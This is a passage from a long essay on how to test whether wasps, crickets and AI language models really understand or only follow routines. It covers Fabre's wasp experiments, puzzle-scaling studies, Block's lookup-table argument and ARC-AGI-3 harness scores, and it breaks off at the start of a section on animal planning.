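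Most philosophers and computer scientists know the wasp story from *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963) by the engineer Dean Wooldridge, who compared the wasp's behaviour to subroutines stored in a computer. Douglas Hofstadter quoted him in *Scientific American* in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical. Daniel Dennett returned to the story for thirty years, partly to express the fear that people are sphexish too, only less obviously.

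In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to its source and found that Fabre's original results were mixed. A few lines after the forty repetitions, Fabre describes a second colony of the same species. After two or three trials, a wasp there seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in, and sooner or later her neighbours did too. The next day, at another site, the wasps were fooled every time. Fabre decided that the adaptable wasps were exceptions, which suited his belief that God had given each species its own fixed instincts.

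Wooldridge's probable source was *The Science of Life* (1931), by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. It reports the forty repetitions and, in the same paragraph, an American wasp that stopped repeating. Wooldridge left out the American wasp. He also left out Fabre's name, which made the story harder to check. The story still appears in teaching material, such as NC State University's *Case Study*, which presents Fabre's experiment as a clear illustration of innate behaviour.

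Later experimenters got very different numbers, as Keijzer's review shows.

| Experimenter | Wasps | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, 1900 | One *Sphex ichneumonea* | 4, 4 and 7 on three different days, then dragged the prey in |
| Gerard Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila campestris* | Up to 20, then dragged the prey in |
| Walter Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | At most 3 or 4 |
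| Jane Brockmann, 1985 | 31 *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 12 wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, and 10 stopped repeating it |

Of Brockmann's other nine wasps, five gave up looking for their prey and four failed to finish for other reasons. Anyone testing only one of her 31 wasps would have had about a 40% chance of seeing the endless loop and a 30% chance of seeing a wasp escape from it. Either result could have been mistaken for how wasps behave in general.

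Repeating the visit may not even be a mistake. Teschner noticed that some wasps turn round inside the burrow so they can come out head first and grab the prey. Such a wasp can't simply skip the visit, because she would first have to learn to turn round at the entrance. Brockmann thought going in again helps keep prey from getting stuck in the burrow, and Teschner mentioned parasites as another possible reason to check. If the visit is still useful, the cricket test hasn't separated the routine from its purpose.

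The wasps that stopped repeating the visit don't prove much either. Many animal responses fade with repetition, so a wasp could stop without working anything out. Teschner's wasp number 91 is more interesting. Her burrow was on a steep slope, and her caterpillar kept sliding away while she turned round. After six failures she gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the entrance and held it back with her legs as she turned. This looks like a new solution to a real problem, but it was one success by one wasp, so it could have been a lucky grip.

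Fabre did a better test for the same book. He took the prey and the egg out of a burrow that a wasp was closing. The wasp went in, came out and finished sealing the empty burrow. Closing an empty burrow protects nothing, so this time the routine no longer served its purpose, and the wasp followed it anyway.

Keijzer suggests that the forty repetitions became famous because they appeal to people with opposite views. Fabre used them to separate insects from human minds, while Wooldridge and Dennett used them to suggest that human minds are mechanical too. The experimenter also seems to control the wasp completely, and people are less inclined to see a moving thing as alive when they control its movements.

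### Wasps that inspect before they feed

The heath sand wasp, *Ammophila pubescens*, gives experimenters more to change. A female digs a short burrow, puts in one paralysed caterpillar and lays an egg on it. A few days later she opens the burrow to check it. If the egg hasn't hatched, she puts off bringing food. If parasites have got in, she abandons the nest, and if the larva is healthy, she brings more caterpillars. She may have up to nine nests at different stages.

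Baerends had already experimented on these wasps (his *A. campestris* is now usually classed as the same species). He replaced their burrows with plaster nests so that he could change what was inside. When he altered the size of the larva or the number of caterpillars before the morning inspection, the wasp adjusted how much food she brought that day. When he made similar changes after the inspection, she mostly did not adjust, even though she was going in and out of the nest with food. A wasp guided by the larva's hunger should have responded at either time. Her behaviour fits a narrower rule, in which the morning inspection sets the amount for the day.

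Jeremy Field and colleagues followed wild females in Surrey for *Memory and the scheduling of parental care in an insect population in the wild* (2025). According to the University of Exeter, where Field works, only 1.5% of 1,293 food deliveries went to other females' nests, although hundreds of burrows were mixed together in bare sand. The mothers usually fed their offspring in order of age, and Cosmos reports that they chose the oldest 81% of the time. When a larva died, the mother laid a new egg in its place and put that nest last in the feeding order.

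The researchers also swapped some of the first caterpillars for larger ones. Mothers waited longer before bringing more food to these offspring and started new nests in the meantime. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling*, the mothers remembered the age order without checking the nests again, but inspecting the better-fed offspring led them to delay feeding those offspring. Cosmos instead says that the wasps remembered which offspring had started with more food.

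In *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026) changed when food arrived by offering 277 wasps a paralysed caterpillar at the burrow entrance, at the start or end of each stage of nesting.

| Stage | Accepted at the start | Accepted at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Digging a new nest | 0 of 93 | 30 of 33 |
| Laying an egg | 7 of 12 | 29 of 30 |
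| Inspecting an old nest | 3 of 25 | 21 of 25 |
| Bringing more food | 19 of 33 | 25 of 26 |

The change at inspection is striking because wasps often left less than a minute after they arrived. Oi and colleagues conclude that whether a wasp accepts the prey depends on what she learns inside. Other experiments make that plausible, but this one didn't vary what was inside the nest. Acceptance rose during all four stages, so a rule such as "take prey once you have finished in the burrow" would produce much the same results. An experimenter could settle this by combining the two methods, putting a healthy larva in some nests and an unhatched egg in others, then offering every wasp a caterpillar as she came out.

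These wasps remember where their nests are and which is oldest, and they use what they find inside, which is far more than anyone would expect from the forty repetitions. But a few conditional rules could account for nearly all of it without any planning. A wasp following the rule "feed the nest with the oldest egg first" automatically feeds a replacement egg's nest last, because that egg is now the youngest. "If there is plenty of food left, come back later" explains the longer wait after a large caterpillar. Rosenheim (2021) notes that wasps often adjust the number of prey they bring to the size of each one, which a mother could do by adding prey until the pile is big enough. All these rules refer to the past or the present, and they achieve what a planner would want without the wasp having to represent a starving larva or compare possible schedules.

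### Designing the change

These experiments suggest some rules for anyone designing a test.

The experimenter should change one thing at a time. Moving a cricket by hand may also disturb the sand or leave a smell, and then the experimenter can't tell what the wasp is responding to. Brockmann put the prey in fifteen positions that differed only in distance and direction, and she used them in random order so that she wouldn't confuse the effect of distance with that of the wasp's growing experience.

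The changed task must still be solvable with the information and body the animal has. If the cricket has vanished, the wasp can't drag it into the burrow whether or not she understands what she is doing, so her failure wouldn't be evidence either way.

The experimenter should also make a change that doesn't affect the purpose of the behaviour. Field and colleagues replaced the plugs of soil and stones that sealed some nests with plugs made by other females. The owners found their nests as usual and didn't hesitate, so the wasps evidently don't change their behaviour whenever someone interferes with a nest. Without a control like this, an experimenter can mistake alarm for good judgement. Suppose one system changes its behaviour after 80% of relevant changes and 75% of irrelevant ones, and another does so after 60% and 5%. The first looks better if we count only the relevant changes, but it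 responds to irrelevant ones almost as often. The second is much better at telling which changes matter, though it misses 40% of them.

We can learn a lot about one wasp from forty trials, but little about its species. Even testing a whole colony may not be enough, because Fabre found that wasps in the same colony behaved alike while colonies differed from each other. Experimenters should therefore test many individuals from several places.

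Finally, researchers should record how much the behaviour adjusts and how quickly. *Interpreting insect behavior through the lens of executive functions* (Baran, Obidziński and Hohol, 2025) describes experiments in which crickets had to find a cool spot on an uncomfortably hot floor. Frightened crickets normally stay close to walls, which didn't help them here, and over repeated trials they gradually stopped doing so. A single trial would not have shown this improvement. Baran and colleagues interpret the change as the crickets suppressing a reflex, but they warn that behaviour which looks flexible can still come from a specialised routine.

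Some of these rules are easier to follow with a language model than with an animal. A wasp whose cricket has been moved once is changed by the experience, but an experimenter can ask the same model a question again with one word changed, and the model will have no memory of the first attempt. (Rewording published questions can also detect memorised answers, which is a separate use of the method.) The hard part is choosing a change that matters to the ability being tested.

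### Explaining a concept and using it

One useful change is to ask the model to use the same concept in a different task. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and about 94% of the definitions were right. The researchers then asked the models to apply the concepts they had defined correctly. When deciding whether something was an instance of a concept, the models were wrong about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper reports this as 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing. The models also made many mistakes when writing or editing examples.

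In one case, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no.

Mancoridis and colleagues explain why an exam that works for people might not work for a model. A concept such as "even number" determines the answers to endlessly many questions, but an exam can include only a few. The exam works if everyone who answers those correctly would also answer the rest correctly. Teachers can write such exams because pupils misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A pupil may think that even numbers end in 2, 4, 6 or 8, and a question about 10 will reveal that mistake. But no teacher would think to check for a pupil who is right about every number below 1,000 and guesses above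 it. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, they can pass a good human exam and then fail questions that anyone who passed should find easy. The researchers call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is supposed to have built.

The argument probably gives people too much credit. In the 1990s the Harvard physicist Eric Mazur found that students who could solve standard textbook problems did badly on simple questions about the same laws of motion. One student asked whether to answer according to what he had taught her or how she thought about these things. Comparing people and models on the same pairs of questions would show how far the gap between defining a concept and using it is specific to models.

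Still, the experiment shows that a good definition was weak evidence that these models could apply a concept. Since understanding includes being able to use knowledge, a judge should give the applied questions more weight. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, found similar unevenness in older models, which did well on standard language tests but often failed after small changes in context that wouldn't be expected to trouble a person.

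These error rates will soon be out of date. Even within Mancoridis's study, the models differed greatly. When the researchers asked each model to write an example and later judge it, GPT-4o often contradicted itself, while DeepSeek-R1, which produces reasoning text before it answers, seldom did. Newer models need to be tested before anyone applies these figures to them.

### Puzzles that get longer

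Another way to change the situation is to make a task longer while keeping its rules the same. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple did this with four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopping place. The player may move only one disc at a time and never put a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs take 7, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

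The models, which included DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved the small puzzles, but as the puzzles grew, the models' accuracy fell to zero. Just before that point they began to produce less reasoning text, though they had room for much more. Putting a complete method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of basic limits in the models' reasoning.

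Some of the test items were impossible. In the river-crossing puzzle, several pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, with rules about who may be left with whom. If the boat holds three, there is no solution for six or more pairs. A model that correctly answered "this can't be done" would have scored zero. Alex Lawsen pointed this out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a half-joking reply that listed Claude Opus as first author. He later acknowledged mistakes elsewhere in the reply, but he was right that these puzzles had no solution.

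Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room to write the answer. They could produce about 64,000 tokens, and if each move takes around 10 tokens, a list of moves for thirteen discs needs about 82,000. Lack of room therefore explains the failures on the largest puzzles. It probably doesn't explain why models began to fail at around eight discs, which need only about 2,600 tokens.

Occasional slips may explain more of the drop in scores. Shojaee and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if every move was legal and the puzzle was solved. Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability 0.99 and never recovers from a mistake. It would solve three discs, which take 7 moves, 93% of the time. It would solve eight discs, which take 255 moves, about 8% of the time, and ten discs about once in 30,000 attempts. The score falls sharply even though the model's accuracy per move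 is unchanged. With a probability of 0.999 per move, it would solve eight discs 77% of the time. A sudden drop in the final score is therefore poor evidence of a sudden loss of understanding, and an experimenter should also record where the first mistake occurs.

When Lawsen asked models for a program that would print the moves for a fifteen-disc Tower of Hanoi, they could write one. That shows they could state the method in a usable form, but many textbooks include such programs, so the models may have memorised one.

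Later experiments separated these explanations. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the impossible river crossings, and models then solved versions with more than a hundred pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still struggled at around eight discs, even when the researchers let them work in stages, so lack of room wasn't the whole problem.

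Akshit Sinha and colleagues examined the slips in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They had models look up numbers and keep a running total, giving them all the information they needed and exact instructions. Many models still lost accuracy over long runs, and they made more mistakes once their own earlier mistakes were in the text. OpenAI's GPT-5, released two months after the Apple paper, could carry out more than a thousand steps in one go when it used reasoning text. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked a small model for one move at a time, repeated each request, and chose the move by vote.

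The voting result shows that a system built from small models can get every move right if something catches their errors. It doesn't prove that the small model understood the puzzle, since the researchers supplied the strategy and divided up the work. Together with GPT-5's longer runs, the result makes the collapse of early 2025 look more like trouble carrying out long procedures than a fixed limit on what language models can work out.

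### When something else causes the failure

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, what someone knows, from *performance*, what they do with it on a given occasion. A person who knows English still stumbles over words when tired. Poor performance therefore does not always mean a lack of competence, and a judge who forgets this will underestimate what an animal or machine understands. This happened with the dogs that failed to find a hidden reward because the moving container distracted them. According to Voudouris and colleagues, later studies using several independent measures suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

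With language models, the distraction can be in how the text is split up before it reaches the network. Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse studied this in *Tokenization counts* (2024). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left, so 1234567 became 123, 456 and 7. People add from the right, where the units line up, but the models' last group could hold only units in one number and hundreds, tens and units in the other. When the researchers wrote the number as 1,234,567, the groups became 1, 234 and 567, and the models added much more accurately. Since the commas give no information about the answer, the models must already have had a fairly good way of adding, which the original grouping disrupted.

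The psychologist Chaz Firestone proposed rules for avoiding such mistakes in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). One is to give machines human limits. Tiny changes to a picture can fool an image network but not a person, partly because human eyes can't detect them. A fairer test might blur the network's picture to match human eyesight. Another rule is to give people the machine's limits. A network may have to choose one label from a fixed list, whereas a person can say that the picture looks like nothing in particular. When people have to choose from the same list, they can often guess which label the network gave. Firestone also recommends adapting the task to each kind of subject, even if the two tests then look different.

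Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf apply similar ideas to language models in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, which describes two mistakes. The first is to overlook that a model can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, people had done better than models at keeping track of grammar in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, the larger ones did better than the people had. The second mistake is to assume that a model lacks an ability because it uses a method people don't. A network can add if its method works for numbers it has never seen, even if that method is strange.

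These rules can become an excuse for any failure, since someone can always suggest that an ability is present but blocked. To make the suggestion testable, they should name the obstacle, predict that performance will improve without it, and remove it without giving away the answer. Adding commas, as Singh and Strouse did, meets these requirements. Including a worked solution to the same sum in the prompt would give away the answer, because a model that couldn't add might copy it. If performance doesn't improve once the supposed obstacle is gone, the original failure becomes better evidence that the ability is missing.

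## Testing success on unfamiliar tasks

Changing one feature of a familiar task can show whether a system depends on a routine for that task. Giving the system a different task can show whether its success came from a more general ability. For example, a pocket calculator multiplies large numbers faster than any accountant, but it can't give advice about a tax return.

### Descartes and the clock

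In Part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes imagines machines that look and move like people, and gives two ways to tell them from real people. The first is to test their language, because Descartes couldn't conceive of a machine that would reply sensibly to anything anyone said, as even the dullest people can, though one might ask what you want when you touch it in one place and cry out when you touch it in another. The second is to test their actions, because a machine might do some things better than we do but would fail at others, which would show that it wasn't acting from understanding.

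Descartes argued that a machine needs a special arrangement of its parts for each action, whereas reason is a "universal instrument" that helps in every situation. He thought that no machine could, in practice, contain enough arrangements to cope with everything in life.

Descartes then applies the action test to animals. In a letter to the Marquess of Newcastle (1646), he says that animals do many things better than we do because they act mechanically, "like a clock which tells the time better than our judgement does". Aquinas had used clocks to show that order can come from a maker, while Descartes is interested in how little else a clock can do. His argument about animals has four steps:

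1. If an animal did one thing better than us by reasoning, it would have more reason than we have.
2. Reason helps with everything, so an animal with more reason would do everything better.
3. The animal does many other things worse.
4. So it didn't do the first thing by reasoning.

The conclusion follows, but the first two steps are too strong. How well anyone does something also depends on practice, memory, senses and body. A bat is better than a physicist at catching moths in the dark because it can locate them by echo. Human ability is uneven too. A good surgeon may be a terrible cook, but we don't conclude that she operates without thinking. A weaker version of the second step is more reasonable. Someone who can reason should do at least passably at many tasks if she has the information and the body they require.

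Descartes also concludes in the *Discourse* that animals have no minds at all. His argument could show at most that a particular performance came from something narrower than general reason, but a narrow ability may still include some understanding. In the letter he admits that someone could suppose animals have a less perfect kind of thought. He replies only that they would then need immortal souls, which he finds hard to believe of oysters and sponges.

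Computers have undermined Descartes's claim that every action needs its own arrangement of parts, since one computer can run any number of programs. A machine can also combine procedures. With twenty simple operations, it can produce 20³, or 8,000, different sequences of three if operations can repeat and follow one another in any order. A phone that tells the time, plays chess and translates French is no evidence of a universal instrument, because someone may have installed a separate program for each task. A better version of Descartes's test uses tasks that nobody prepared the machine for.

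*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on a series of puzzle tests, makes an argument much like Descartes's. If AI systems do well at tasks people find hard but fail at tasks people find easy, the survey takes this as a sign that they rely on surface features instead of abstract reasoning. But a task can be hard for people for reasons that don't apply to machines. For example, we struggle to multiply eight-digit numbers in our heads because we can't keep track of all the digits. An odd mixture of successes and failures is good evidence that a machine works differently from us, but to show that it relies on a surface feature, a researcher has to identify the feature and test whether the machine depends on it.

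### A machine with every reply on file

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test much like Descartes's language test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought that if the judge can't, we should be as willing to say that the machine thinks as we are to say that a person does.

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* argues that passing such a test doesn't guarantee intelligence. Block imagines a machine that looks up its replies. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To keep that party consistent, they might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge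 answers with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on until the hour is up.

The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block doesn't think this criticism applies to every machine that people design. He argues that if programmers built a machine that learns and solves problems, its solutions would be its own, just as our intelligence is ours even though our parents helped to produce it.

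He compares his machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. The man uses each grandmaster's moves against the other, so both see brilliant play but are really playing each other.

Block's example doesn't show that intelligent behaviour is poor evidence of intelligence. Someone could in principle forge a perfect banknote, so looking genuine doesn't guarantee that a note is genuine, but most notes that look genuine are.

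### How big the table would have to be

Dennett replied that nobody could build such a machine, an objection Block had already considered. Block supposed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations. He answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. I think his answer succeeds against that claim. But someone judging a real chatbot wants to know what is probably producing its replies, so it matters that a table that large couldn't exist.

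In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque (2009) shows this by imagining a person in a room who can't add. People pass in sheets of paper, each with twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person uses a book to find each total.

One possible book is a table of answers. Each of the twenty numbers has 10¹⁰ possible values, so the table needs (10¹⁰)²⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, entries. If the universe has about 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, as Levesque says, each atom would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ answers, and common estimates of the number of atoms are far lower. A partial table with 10²⁰ entries, which he thought was about the limit of what anyone could build in 2009, would include a randomly chosen sheet with a probability of only 10²⁰ ÷ 10²⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹⁸⁰.

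The other book is a pamphlet containing the sums of all 100 pairs of single digits and instructions for using them. The person starts with the right-hand column and adds its twenty digits one at a time to a running total. He writes down the last digit of the total, carries the rest to the next column, and repeats this for all ten columns. Adding a digit to the running total takes three look-ups, one for each digit of the total, so the whole sum takes 10 × 20 × 3, or 600 look-ups. If the sheet had one more number, the table would have to be ten billion times as big, while the person with the pamphlet would need only 30 more look-ups.

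Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, works out how long a conversation a stored table could support. Ordinary speech carries about 5 bits of information per word, he estimates, or 16.7 bits per second at 200 words a minute. Each extra bit doubles the number of conversations that the table has to cover, so

longest conversation in seconds = log₂(storage in bits) ÷ 16.7

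Shieber generously assumes that the table fills the universe and stores one bit in every Planck volume, a unit far smaller than an atom. That gives about 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 610, so the table would run out after 37 seconds. A universe ten times as wide would add only 0.6 seconds. Signals from the far side of such a table would take billions of years to arrive. If the machine must be small enough to reply before the conversation ends, the limit falls to about 27 seconds.

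Critics of Turing's test say that intelligence requires something more than the right replies. Shieber argues that the test can reveal whether a machine has this extra property. For example, a machine that can talk about anything for five minutes can't be reading its replies from a table.

### What broad success rules out

Someone can succeed without understanding even if he doesn't use a table of answers. Levesque argues that a person who memorises the pamphlet really can add, but points out that this person may never have heard of addition. The person might not even realise that the marks on the paper are numbers. He couldn't explain why he carries a digit, or work out how to subtract. So success at sums drawn from all 10²⁰⁰ possibilities would show that he has a general method, but not that he understands why it works.

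Even ruling out a table of stored answers depends on how the examiner chooses the questions. If a program has stored the answers to half of all possible questions and fails the rest, it would get twenty randomly chosen questions all right only about once in a million attempts. If it had stored 90% of the answers, it would get all twenty right about 12% of the time.

Examiners seldom choose questions at random, and many people ask chatbots similar ones, so a program that stores a tiny fraction of possible conversations could cover a large share of actual ones. Block suggests that a modest set of stored conversations, together with tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well as an ordinary person who is bored and only half listening. To rule out such a program, an examiner needs questions that the designers didn't expect. To test understanding, some of these should also require the same knowledge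 as the expected questions, but for a different purpose.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling stones. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict orbits, then tested whether it could use what it had learned to calculate forces.

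They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network to predict where the planets would be next. The network was of the same general type as a language model, had 109 million adjustable numbers, and received only coordinates. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

The researchers then trained the network a little further on a related task, predicting the force on a planet. According to Newton's law, the force is

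*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A physicist who knows this law can work out the force all along an orbit from a few measurements. If the network's predictions of orbits already depended on masses and distances in the way Newton described, a few examples should have been enough for it too.

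When the researchers gave the network the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, it predicted the forces at the other points poorly. They then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

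As a check, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple program that based each prediction on the two most similar cases it had seen. The search found Newton's law from that program's predictions all five times. A system that used the right quantities could therefore solve the task.

In a broader test that didn't depend on force, the researchers made up 100 quantities, each determined in a simple way by the state of a solar system (its masses, positions and velocities). For each quantity, they trained a separate copy of the network on 100 examples. A network that relied on the state should give similar answers for systems in similar states, but this one often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for different ones.

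The comparison with the simple program isn't quite fair. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit round a much heavier star, just as heavy and light stones fall at the same rate. The coordinates therefore gave the network almost no information about the planet's mass, which it needed in order to calculate the force. However, Vafa and colleagues' other tests make this an unlikely explanation for the whole failure:

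- For our own solar system, they scaled the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1, which removes the effect of mass.
- In the test with simulated systems, they included two true force values from every orbit that they would later test. Anyone who knew the law could have calculated the rest from those.
- They trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements reveal more about both masses, and it did no better.

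I think the experiment is good evidence that this network learned to predict almost perfectly without learning a law it could easily use on other tasks. It is weaker evidence that the network contained no information about gravity, because further training may be a poor way to reveal it. Looking at the network's internal activity could help settle this.

Vafa and colleagues trained several networks on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and the networks' preferred next moves were legal more than 99% of the time. When the researchers trained one network further to reconstruct the board, it often got some pieces wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network seems to have tracked the details that affected which moves were legal and neglected some others.

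But training on moves did help with other tasks. A network that had learned to predict moves could later learn to identify which colour had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the same kind of network without that training. So even incomplete knowledge can carry over to a new task.

The researchers also ran a small test on three language models of the time: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions, with the correct force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. Most of the results were poor, although the models' training text included plenty of physics. The researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise a law that had probably appeared many times in that text. People often fail at this too, as when a student knows a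 formula but doesn't see that it applies to a problem.

### Games without instructions

Vafa and colleagues gave their network examples of the new task, but another kind of test makes the system work out what the task is. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a collection of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore to discover what each action does and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win.

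*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that earlier tests in the series used fixed puzzles, which developers can train models to solve using targeted material. High scores may therefore reflect practice more than general ability. Its new games are meant to require only basic knowledge that all players have, such as the idea of an object.

ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, who between them solved every one. It scores AI systems by comparing the number of actions they take on each level with the median for the people who finished it. A system that tries everything until something works therefore gets a low score even if it wins. The statement that humans solve 100% of the games refers to the testers' combined result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on ARC Prize's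 scale.

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the benchmark was released in March, AI systems struggled to do well consistently without a lot of outside software. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. Based on similar results, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* suggested that language models had fundamental gaps in their ability to explore and adapt. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for the same new OpenAI model, 62.7% and 99.9%. A judge who had taken the March failures as a permanent limit would have been wrong.

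### Which system took the test?

A language model only produces text, so it needs another program, called a *harness*, to play a game. The harness describes the screen to the model, sends the model's actions to the game, and controls how much of the earlier play to include in the next prompt. Playing doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can only learn about the game from what the harness puts in the prompt.

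OpenAI examined this after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the published games. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with *compaction*, which summarises a long record instead of cutting it, the score rose to 38.3%.

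OpenAI had an interest in finding a higher score, but ARC Prize later tested Astra on unpublished games with two harnesses of its own. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
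| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at its lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at its highest with the Standard harness. The adapter preserves the model's own earlier work, which a human player would normally remember, and doesn't seem to reveal any answers. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also play badly, but we wouldn't conclude that she couldn't learn the game.

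The right score depends on the claim. The 62.7% score is relevant to whether Astra can learn a new game with only the notes it writes for itself, and the 99.9% score to what it can do with the memory features OpenAI designed for it. ARC Prize also tried a third arrangement, called PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run programs. For one maze game, it wrote a route-finder, then added programs for fighting guards and predicting patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG result as the performance of the model and its tools together.

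Models should also be compared using the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol.

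Astra's results are hard to explain by blind trial and error. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Its notes included rules of the games and sequences of actions to take. These sequences look like plans, but an experimenter would have to alter the notes to see whether they guided its moves. Astra is also unlikely to have remembered solutions, because the games were unpublished.

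The results don't show how unfamiliar the games were to Astra. A model that has practised on thousands of similar games may have learned good general habits, such as trying each control once and watching what moves. People who play a lot of video games have the same advantage. These habits are a real ability, but they might not help much with fixing a broken boiler. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike many other problems.

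A model may also score about as well as people on a game without learning it the way they do. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (October 2026) provides recordings of people thinking aloud as they play ARC-AGI-3, which researchers can compare with public records of models playing. This could show, for example, whether people and models form the same wrong ideas about a game before they find the right one.

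## Testing whether an animal plans for a future need

An animal can do well on an unfamiliar task just by exploring it and reacting to what happens. To find out whether it plans, an experimenter has to make it choose some time before the event the choice is for. The animal must also have no other good reason to make that choice, and most disputes about animal planning are over this requirement.

### Other reasons to prepare

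Animals can prepare for the future by instinct. A squirrel born in spring buries nuts in its first autumn, before it has been through a winter. Scrub-jays, North American relatives of crows, also hide food for later, which biologists call *caching*. They keep caching even if they never get any of the food back, and when they have no food they sometimes hide stones. Storing food is poor evidence of planning, so experimenters look at details that an inborn habit might not determine, such as which food a bird hides and where.

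Behaviour driven by present hunger can also look like foresight. Someone who shops for breakfast on an empty stomach may fill her basket just because she is hungry. If she shops after a large dinner, we can be more confident that she is planning for the morning.

An animal may also repeat a choice because it brought a reward before, as when a rat presses a lever for food. To rule this out, the experimenter needs a choice that has never brought a reward, or options that have all brought equal rewards.

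### The spoon test and the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis

The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished *semantic* memory, for facts, from *episodic* memory, for events in one's own life. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (Davies and Clayton, 2024) describes Clive Wearing, who lost his episodic memory after a brain infection. He can still play the organ and conduct a choir, but he forgets events within seconds and can't imagine his own future. Brain scans of healthy people show similar activity when they remember past events and when they imagine future ones.

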